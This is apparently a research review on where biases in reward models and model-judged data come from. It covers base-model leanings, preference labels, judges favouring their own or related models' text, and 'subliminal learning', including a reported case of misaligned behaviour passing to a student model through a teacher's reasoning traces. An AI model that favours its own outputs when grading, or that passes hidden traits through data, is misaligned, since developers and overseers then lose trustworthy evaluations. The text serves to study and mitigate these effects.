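The ten published models also differ in more than their base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. The comparison alone therefore can't show that the base model is responsible.

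### The same leaning before reward training

If the base models are responsible, the leaning should be visible in them before any reward training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to agency and communion nouns. They found the same split in the instruction-tuned versions and in the versions that had only had pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

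They also found a way to treat the difference between two language models as a reward. When developers train a model $\pi_1$ to maximise a reward $r$, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started, the ideal result is a model $\pi_2$ with

$$\pi_2(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

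$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the ranking. This works for any two models that can produce the same answers, even if nobody trained one into the other. With Gemma as $\pi_1$ and Llama as $\pi_2$, $r$ is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

The plain ratio has a practical problem, which is that answers neither model would ever give can dominate it. Suppose that the first model gives a junk token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the second gives it $10^{-9}$. The log ratio is 6.9. A word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 has a log ratio of only 1.6, although this is the change a user would notice. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

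$$\text{weighted score}=\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q-\log p)$$

The real word now scores 0.48 and the junk token scores almost zero. A check of the measure used a copy of Gemma trained to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". The weighted score ranked all ten highest.

Among more than 85,000 tokens scored in the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score (0.50) and "Love" the second lowest (−0.39). The pair of asterisks that starts bold text scored lowest, so the largest difference between the two models was in formatting. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that Christian and colleagues tried.

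The gap mostly grew with model size, and the researchers take this as a sign that the effect gets stronger. It could also mean that larger models put more probability on their top answer. Because the score is weighted by probability, two models that each put nearly all their probability on a different word will show a large gap, even if their broader values are no further apart than those of smaller models.

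### Training on identical data

For the controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same settings. They trained one pair of models on about 77,000 preference pairs collected by Skywork, and others on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. Every 1,000 training steps, they saved a copy of each model and repeated the token search.

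With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed during the first third of training, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based one raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The rankings then settled, and a gap remained after all 77,000 pairs. The amount of data affected the gap more than its source, which made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. That estimate is based on very few runs, since only the largest Unified Feedback set was above that size.

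Two results suggest that 100,000 pairs won't always remove a base model's leaning. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on the Skywork data and persisted with 106,000 Unified Feedback pairs. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models also showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its values too. But some developers now use far more data, such as the 26 million curated pairs behind *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and these experiments don't show how much, if any, of a base model's leaning remains at that scale.

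The training runs covered only models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and two dimensions of value. All the scores are for single words, whereas reward models normally judge whole responses. The 2025 study found similar patterns in high-scoring answers of several tokens, so the effect is less likely to be limited to single words. Nobody in either study trained a chatbot with these reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's conversation is an inference.

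Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, reached a similar conclusion using a different test on trained chatbots. They asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and used the answers to estimate how much weight a model gives to being informative, being kind, and appearing to balance the two in a certain way. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on two preference datasets: UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which people labelled.

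UltraFeedback made both models put more weight on information, and HH-RLHF made both put more on kindness. But the difference between the base models persisted through training on either dataset, with Qwen always putting more weight on information than the other model. The result is only weak evidence about how human and model labels differ in their effects, because HH-RLHF focuses more on avoiding harm and UltraFeedback more on following instructions.

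### When preference data changes values

Preference data may still carry values, even though the data source had only a small effect in Christian and colleagues' runs. Both of their datasets are general-purpose, and a reward model learns only from differences between the two responses in a pair. If both responses to a question about immigration take the same position, the reward model can't learn from the label which position to prefer.

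Pairs like this seem to be common. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the positions taken by responses in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected responses took similar positions and differed mainly in length, tone and style. Training on these pairs changed models' positions relatively little. The researchers call the changes "minimal", but that understates some of them. On climate change, one training method raised the average probability of a supportive answer by 0.27.

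Qwen2.5 72B then wrote a pair of responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one for a position and one against it. When the supportive response was always labelled as preferred, direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 0.53. Reinforcement learning with a reward model, a method that penalises movement away from the starting point, hardly changed it. Preference data can therefore shift values a great deal, but the shift depends on the training method as well as the labels.

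The training stage that usually comes first, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, had a large effect even with ordinary data. A model trained on WildChat, a set of real chats with GPT-3.5, became more neutral about immigration, and one trained on Alpaca, a dataset written by a model, became more supportive. These shifts matched the datasets, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions. A model that writes training data can thus pass on a leaning before any preference labels are used.

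In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mixture of opinions more precisely. They built training sets from survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, varying the share of Democratic answers from 0% to 100%. When a model already leaned towards one party, imitation training on a balanced set restored an even split, but DPO on a balanced set barely changed the leaning. Removing a strong leaning with DPO required a training set with a clear majority of answers from the other side.

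The DPO loss explains why. Suppose that a share $s$ of the labels favours answer A over answer B, and training continues until the loss is as low as possible. Then

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B)}+\frac1\beta\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With balanced labels, the last term is zero and the model keeps its original odds. If it starts at 100 to 1 against A and $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting, about 61% of the labels have to favour A to make the odds even. Under the same formula, a small imbalance can become a large one, since a model that starts at even odds would end at about 58 to 1 in favour of A if 60% of the labels favoured A. Liu and colleagues found that training amplified imbalances on the questions it covered, although they also found this with imitation training, which the formula doesn't describe.

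Whatever the base model preferred, an ordinary reward model's loss is lowest when $r(A)-r(B)=\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, where $s$ is the share of labels that prefer A. Given enough training on relevant pairs, balanced labels should therefore make the reward model neutral. So I expect a base model's leaning to survive mainly on questions that the preference data rarely covers. This fits the finding that the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models' rankings of agency and communion words narrowed and then stabilised.

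### Labels from models and labels from people

Model-written labels differ from human ones more on some questions than on others. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that UltraFeedback's labels agree with people's only 59% to 68% of the time. Many of these disagreements may be close calls, because GPT-4 often gave both responses the same score.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) measures how often various judges go against principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm. GPT-4o decided which response in a pair each of 21 principles favoured. For pairs where at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, the paper counts how often each judge chose the other response. The pairs came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and from a second safety dataset, PKU's Safe-RLHF.

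| Judge | HH-RLHF | Safe-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward model trained on people's labels, Llama 3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Reward model trained on people's labels, Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o also interpreted the principles, so its near-perfect record mostly shows that it agrees with itself. Claude and DeepSeek may do better than people because they read the principles as GPT-4o does, because people label less carefully, or because the models could decline to choose in hard cases. On Safe-RLHF, the two trained reward models are much closer to the people who labelled their data than to any of the three language models. On HH-RLHF, they fall about midway between people and DeepSeek. The two reward models have nearly equal rates on both datasets despite their different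 base models, which suggests that data matters more than the base model when the data covers the question directly. The two reward models could still disagree about individual pairs.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models chose which patient should receive a transplant. Unlike people, they never expressed indecision until the researchers trained them on human decisions. If such models labelled a dataset, they would pick a firm winner in cases where many people would refuse to choose.

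Human labels don't solve the problem if the candidate responses are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that current language models offer such a narrow range of values that standard ways of collecting preferences fail to capture how much people differ. An annotator can't choose a traditional answer, for example, if no model wrote one. Sampling the candidates differently improved the results.

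In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that leanings in labels carry over into the reward. They broke Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should behave, into 329 criteria. Three other language models used the constitution to rank responses and scored the responses on 89 of the criteria. The reward was a weighted sum of these scores, with the weights chosen to reproduce the rankings.

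A reward computed as a weighted sum has no base model, so any bias in its weights must come from the model that did the ranking and scoring. Gaebler and colleagues found that the fitted reward encouraged sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. In a separate experiment with gender-biased labels, ordinary reward models largely reproduced the gender bias.

None of these studies has people and a language model label the same political or moral pairs, then trains the same base model separately on each set of labels. That experiment would directly measure the effect of model-written labels.

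### Audits that ignore the base model

An auditor who compares reward models built on different base models can mistake a base model's bias for bias in the labels. Suppose a reward model built on Llama with human labels prefers the communion-oriented answer in 45% of test pairs, and one built on Gemma with labels from a language model prefers it in 60%. If Llama with model labels scores 48% and Gemma with human labels scores 57%, the labels account for only 3 points of the 15-point difference and the base model for 12. A base model's bias can also cancel out a bias in the labels and make biased data look harmless.

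Research on political bias shows how hard it is to find the source of a bias without testing all four combinations. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that every open reward model it tested leaned left. The researchers also trained reward models on datasets of true and false statements, with explicitly political content removed, and these leaned left in 11 of 12 cases. They suggested that reward-model training might introduce part of the bias. But they trained models from only one family, Pythia, which could already have leaned left.

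*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with survey answers from 60 demographic groups. The best-matching groups were largely the same across models, and the closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education. The models differed in both data and base model, so the results can't separate their effects. The method may also affect the results, because it converts reward scores into probabilities even though the scale of the scores is arbitrary. A reward model with a narrow range of scores will seem to hold evenly divided opinions, and so to match groups whose members disagree.

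*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) applies the full design to other biases. It takes two language models and trains each on both its own instruction data and the other's. If models trained on the same data show similar biases, the biases probably come from the data. If the biases instead stay similar when the same pretrained model is trained on different data, they probably come from pretraining. When four training runs are too expensive, an auditor can at least measure the base model's leaning first, as Christian and colleagues did with word probabilities.

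*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) trained copies of the same base model on either mostly Democratic or mostly Republican feedback. In all three model families tested, the copies moved apart in the expected political direction, even on questions not used in training. Chance differences between runs may explain some of the changed answers, but not the consistent direction.

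A bias can also come mostly from alignment training rather than the base model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that pretrained models almost never changed their answers in response to misleading cues, such as a suggested answer from the user. The internal pattern behind such changes was already weakly present in these models, and alignment training made it three to five times stronger. An auditor who examined only the pretrained model might have found a trace of the bias but would have missed most of its cause.

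Pretraining data can also contain model-written text. Qwen2.5's developers used earlier Qwen chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. A bias that a reward model inherits from such a base model may therefore still have come from a language model, but not from the one that wrote the preference data.

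## Judges that favour their own or related models' text

A bias in model-written labels can also depend on who wrote the text. In some pipelines, one language model writes the dialogues, discards the bad ones and labels the rest, as GPT-5-mini did for Mazza and Levi. A model that overrates its own writing would keep dialogues it should discard, choose its own responses over better ones, and give high scores to any student model that learned to write like it. No step would expose the error, because the same model produces every score. The same problem could arise when different models from one family, such as Qwen or Llama, do these jobs.

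Judges clearly make mistakes in their own favour, but researchers disagree about how many of those mistakes come from favouritism rather than poor judgement.

### The first experiments and two explanations

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare the summaries. They showed each model every pair in both orders and averaged the probability it gave to its own summary. When two models judged the same pairs, these probabilities added up to more than 1, whereas they would have added up to exactly 1 if both models had rated the summaries' quality the same way.

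This suggests favouritism but doesn't prove it. Suppose GPT-4's summaries are better than Llama 2's, and GPT-4 correctly gives them 0.8. If Llama 2 can't tell the difference, it will give its own summaries 0.5, and the total will be 1.3 although neither judge favours itself. Llama 2 was in fact a poor judge, reversing its preference in 89% of cases when the order of the summaries changed.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of people and other models with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and self-preference rose in line with self-recognition. Copies fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition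 causes the preference. They also swapped the author labels on the summaries. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label, but on the other the labels made no clear difference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a different cause. The judges they tested gave higher scores than people did to text with low perplexity (text the judge found easy to predict), whether or not the judge had written it. A model can usually predict its own text easily, so self-preference could be one case of a broader preference for familiar text.

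If judges favour their own text because they recognise it, the developer of a safety dataset can avoid the problem by having one model write and another judge. If they favour it because it is familiar, using a second model works only when the writer's text is also unfamiliar to the judge.

### Preference leakage

A judge might also favour a student model that learned from the judge's text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, define this effect using a generator, a student trained on its text, and a judge that scores the student's answers. Leakage occurs if a judge $J$ that is related to the generator gives the student higher scores on average than an unrelated judge $J'$ of equal ability:

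$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_J(y\mid x)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[s_{J'}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the student's answer to a prompt $x$. The judge and generator are related if they are the same model or belong to the same family. They are also related by inheritance if developers built one from the other or trained one on the other's text.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare the students' answers on two benchmarks. If $W_{AB}$ is how often student $A$ wins when the teacher of student $B$ is the judge, the leakage score is

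$$\mathrm{PLS}=\frac12\left[\frac{W_{AA}-W_{AB}}{W_{AA}+W_{AB}}+\frac{W_{BB}-W_{BA}}{W_{BB}+W_{BA}}\right]$$

The score was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. If the two students were equally good, that score would mean each won about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher was the judge and 38% when the other teacher was. The next table shows how the score changed with the relationship and the training method.

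| Relation of judge to generator | Training of the student | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Imitating answers | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | Imitating answers | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | Imitating answers | 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | Imitating answers | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | Imitating answers | 2.8% |
| Same model | DPO on the model's labels | 5.2% |
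| Same model | None, only examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model that had learned from the judge wrote the data for a new student. The judge's preference for the new student was almost as strong as in the original test. So a developer could choose a generator from a different company than the judge and still have leakage if the generator had learned from the judge's text. Leakage was much weaker when the related model only labelled preference pairs instead of writing the answers.

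The effect did not appear in every pair of teachers. With GPT-4o and Llama as teachers, the score was −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students. Both pairs with large scores included Gemini, so perhaps only Gemini favoured its students, or perhaps GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences.

Differences in the judges' ability could also produce a positive score. Suppose student A deserves to win 70% of the time, A's teacher judges perfectly, and B's teacher can't tell the students apart. Then $W_{AA}$ is 70%, $W_{AB}$ and $W_{BB}$ are 50%, and $W_{BA}$ is 30%. The leakage score is 21%, even though neither judge favours its own student. The definition requires equally capable judges, but calculating the score does not test whether they are.

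Other tests provide better evidence that the students' style matters. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting habits had almost the same effect. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified with 82.4% accuracy which of the three teachers a student had learned from. So the students have recognisable habits, but a judge seems able to favour them without identifying their source, which fits familiarity better than self-recognition.

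### A matched control for hard questions

A judge that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it. If it then chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one, it may be favouring its own text, or it might have chosen any similar wrong answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) uses a matched control to separate these possibilities.

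They select questions that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly. The judge first compares its own answer with the reference answer. It then compares the reference answer with wrong answers that other models gave to the same question. If $s(a)$ is the probability that the judge gives to answer $a$ against the reference, the excess preference for its own answer is

$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - \operatorname{mean}\, s(\text{other models' wrong answers})$$

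Suppose a judge gives 0.7 to its own wrong answer, and 0.6 and 0.5 to two other models' wrong answers. The last two average 0.55, so the excess $\Delta$ is 0.15. Without the control, a researcher would count all of the 0.7 as unearned credit. Averaging $\Delta$ over many questions gives the corrected measure. The table shows some of the published results in percent, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

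| Judge and task | Own wrong or worse answer | Other models' wrong or worse answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths (MATH500) | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths (MATH500) | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
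| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

For Qwen2.5 72B on maths, the control therefore accounts for 63% of the apparent self-preference, though this result comes from only 20 problems. In the last row, the correction reverses the result. On news articles from one of the datasets Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 gave more support to other models' inferior summaries than to its own.

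Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounts for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results remain statistically significant. Individual results vary widely, and negative ones cancel positive ones in the average. On the maths problems, for instance, the mean reduction is 98.8%, but individual reductions range from 63% to 118%. The remaining effect is close to zero for many judges and above 20 percentage points for a few.

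The control may also remove some real favouritism. It matches answers by whether they are right or wrong, so the other models can include members of the judge's own family. If the judge favours the whole family, subtracting its support for their answers hides part of that preference. The control could also overstate favouritism if a strong judge's wrong answers are more convincing than other models'. When Roytburg and colleagues restricted the comparison to models of similar ability, and to answers with the same mistake, the results were similar but less precise.

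The mistakes that the control explains still damage a dataset, because a labeller that gives a wrong answer 34% support does harm regardless of who wrote the answer. But the remedy is different. A better labeller would help, whereas an equally weak model from another company would not.

### Effects that remain after checks for quality

Poor judgement pulls a judge's verdicts towards 50%, as the Llama 2 example showed. This can explain why a weak model overrates its own inferior answers, but not why a judge would pick its own answers more than half the time when they deserve to win less than half. This distinction lets us sort the studies that still report self-preference.

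Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare a judge's verdicts with "gold" judgments, which combine the verdicts of three other models. Their bias score is how often the judge chooses its own answers minus how often the gold judgments favour them. On a sample of 100 comparisons, the gold judgments agreed with human ones 74% of the time. When the judges compared their own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, the score was 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1 for the 14B version. Chen and colleagues conclude that small models are more biased.

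Choosing at random would produce much the same pattern. If the smallest model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it picks them 50% of the time by chance, its score will be 42 points. Roytburg and colleagues found support for this explanation on open-ended requests, where Qwen2.5 0.5B's excess preference disappeared with the matched control. The 14B and 32B versions kept an excess of 9.2 and 11.9 points on these requests, so the larger models may be more biased.

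Some of the smaller differences are harder to attribute to random choices. The gold judgments gave a DeepSeek reasoning model 49.0% of the wins against Llama 3.1 70B, while the model's own judgments gave it 53.8%. This put it ahead of Llama instead of slightly behind, though the 4.8-point difference could partly reflect the gold judges' preferences.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour answers from related models. Models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers from all four families, and no judge was given its own text. The study measured bias by comparing a judge's support for its own family with other judges' support for that same family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, compared with 54.4% from the other judges. For Yi, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%, so both judges favoured their own family by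 7.6 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families would have given 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi. That measure mixes bias with answer quality, and Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

Yi's result could still come from a weak judge that chooses almost at random, but Gemma's could not, because the Gemma judge gave Gemma's answers 54.3% support while the other judges gave them 45.9%. The average bias across the four families was 6.7 points, and it remained after Awuni and colleagues controlled for human judgments of quality. However, two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the comparisons, so this check could have missed small differences in quality.

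Familiarity seems to explain much of judges' preference for their own family's text. The geometric mean probability that a judge assigned to each token was about twice as high for its own family's text as for other text. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the coefficient for family fell by 61%.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference even when the questions had objective answers. Judges checked whether programs would pass particular tests, and Pombal and colleagues compared these verdicts with the results of running the programs. GPT-5 wrongly approved failed tests about 20 times as often for its own programs as for unrelated models' programs. This ratio exaggerates the practical problem, since GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall. When problems were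 grouped by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but this is a weaker control than comparing wrong answers to the same problem.

A judge could make this mistake without favouring its own work. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem when writing a program, it will probably misunderstand it again when checking the program. This would explain why the effect was weak on instructions such as "no commas", which a judge can check directly from the text. Only two of the 12 judges had a statistically significant bias on those instructions.

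On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points higher out of 100 than its usual leniency would predict. The two Llama judges were stricter with themselves than with unrelated models. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference correlated with self-recognition and answer length, but less strongly with perplexity, so it is not settled whether familiarity explains self-preference.

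The direction of self-preference also varied between models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Twenty models compared their own answers with other models' answers of about equal quality, as scored by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other models' answers, and three favoured neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74.1% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19.3% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42.2%.

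The baseline can't remove general preferences for style or length, although it is meant to. It measures how often a judge chooses a target answer from two answers by other models, and each answer serves once as the target. A judge that always chose the longer answer would therefore have a baseline of 50%, as would one that always chose the shorter answer. The baseline corrects only for inconsistent verdicts. LongCat may simply prefer the kind of answer it writes, as a human writer might.

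### Blind judging and false author labels

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style from the comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. The selections contained none of the models' own wording, but a simple classifier still correctly matched 50.7% of them to the model that made them, compared with 10% for guessing.

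When the judges did not know who had made each selection, they rated their own 0.18 points higher, after adjustment for the judges' strictness and the quality of the selections. Excluding two judges that gave nearly every selection similar scores reduced the difference to 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). Such a judge rates its own selections as highly as better ones, which looks like self-preference once the analysis adjusts for quality.

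The judges' biases varied, although their average was near zero. When Chae and colleagues analysed all ten judges and allowed each its own bias, the biases had a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points. The experiment is also a weak test of the familiarity explanation, because all the models chose from the same sentences.

In a second experiment, the judges rated selections of matched quality with a label, sometimes false, that said either "your own selection" or "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, whoever had made them, and the true author made almost no difference (0.02 points). All ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label. Six of them both raised their scores for selections with that label and lowered them for the rest.

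Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Labels therefore also affect judgments of written text, though less strongly and not always in the author's favour.

### Choosing the generator, filter and labeller

The evidence supports a modest bias towards familiar text in some judges, a stronger response to author labels, and many errors that have little to do with authorship. None of the experiments compared safety classifiers trained using one model in every role with classifiers trained using different models. The closest evidence is from *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, which reports no strong pattern of judges being more lenient towards their own family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the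 only judge. Gemini was also the least stable of the three judges and agreed least with people.

For a safety classifier, the main reason to use different models as generator and filter is to catch misreadings of the policy. Suppose the generator and the filter each mislabel 100 of 1,000 dialogues, and the filter discards every dialogue on which they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, the filter misses 10 of the wrong labels and discards 90 correct ones, so 1.2% of the remaining labels are wrong. If the filter shares half of the generator's mistakes, 5.6% are wrong. If it shares all of them, it discards nothing and 10% are wrong.

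A model from another company may still make the same mistakes, because both models may have learned from similar data or from each other. Chen and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations reduced their self-preference to 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the ordinary chat versions. This drop may reflect more similar preferences rather than better judgement. A developer can check for this by comparing both models' errors on a small set of human-labelled dialogues.

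Using several judges helps with biases that differ between them. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference without removing it, and that including accurate judges mattered more than including different families. A vote cannot correct a bias that all the judges share. For example, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of how verbose an answer was correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

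Self-preference matters most in preference data when the two responses in a pair come from different models. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, judges gave their own family 55.1% of the support on average, compared with the 50% expected from neutral judges. A reward model that learned this imbalance would give the family's style a bonus of $\ln(0.551/0.449)\approx 0.20$, about a third of the bonus calculated earlier for lists. A uniform bonus for a generator's style cancels out if both responses come from that generator. If they come from different generators, a developer can choose a labeller unrelated to either.

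Hiding the author from the filter takes fewer resources than adding another model. Panickssery and colleagues got mixed results with swapped labels and Chae and colleagues got stronger ones, but both suggest that a filter's prompt should not identify who wrote the dialogue. If the generator reviews its work later in the same chat, the context reveals the author even without a label, so it is safer to run the review in a new conversation.

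Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges checked specific criteria than when they chose the better of two answers. Martin and Roger's judge, Claude Opus 4.5, checked specific criteria by answering six yes-or-no questions, and it did not write the dialogues. Yang and colleagues reduced bias by an average of 31.5% by having judges compare answers separately on five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. In Li and colleagues' tests on human-labelled comparisons, neither an instruction in the prompt nor a paraphrase of the answers reduced GPT-4's bias towards its students. Adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set reduced the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

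The final test needs its own judge, because a model can also look more accurate on conversations it wrote. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 models by how well they judge generated multi-turn conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the generator, Opus rose from 11th to 3rd and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th, while the other judges' ranks hardly changed. A filter tested only on dialogues written by its own model could therefore seem more accurate than it is.

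*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) uses models from different families for labelling and evaluation. Qwen3 32B labels the preference pairs, and gpt-oss-20b compares the trained models' answers with reference answers. Two of the researchers also labelled 50 of these comparisons for each task, providing a check on the evaluation that doesn't depend on a model.

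## Traits that pass through data that looks unrelated

A generator can also affect a model trained on its text when no judge is involved and nothing in the text looks biased. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student model can take on a trait of its teacher from data with no visible connection to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a student came to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers written by a teacher that preferred owls.

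### The number experiments

Cloud and colleagues gave a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that told it to love owls, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything besides correctly formatted numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on the rest. The student was not given the system prompt, but when asked for its favourite animal in many different wordings, it named owls more often than the original model did.

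Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also occurs with code and written-out reasoning, and when the teacher gets its preference from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. Cloud and colleagues also passed on a harmful trait, misaligned behaviour, through a misaligned model's reasoning.

In the main control, the teacher and student came from different base models, and the effect did not appear, according to the survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). If the numbers had contained a readable hint about owls, another model should have been able to learn it too. The signal must therefore depend on something the teacher and student share.

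The size of the effect varies widely. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but the open model Qwen2.5 7B showed it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-VL 8B on 100,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher. These students named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect in eight new fine-tuning tasks.

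Part of the signal is how often the teacher produces each number. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with resampled ones in small Pythia models, and the resampled lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), however, cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers within each answer, or paraphrasing text, destroys the signal. The position of a number may matter as well as its frequency, or larger models may rely on subtler patterns.

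### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the base model matters. Suppose a teacher takes one small gradient step from its starting parameters, and a student with the same starting parameters then takes one small gradient step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs. To a first approximation, the student's step cannot make it worse at what the teacher learned, and usually makes it better.

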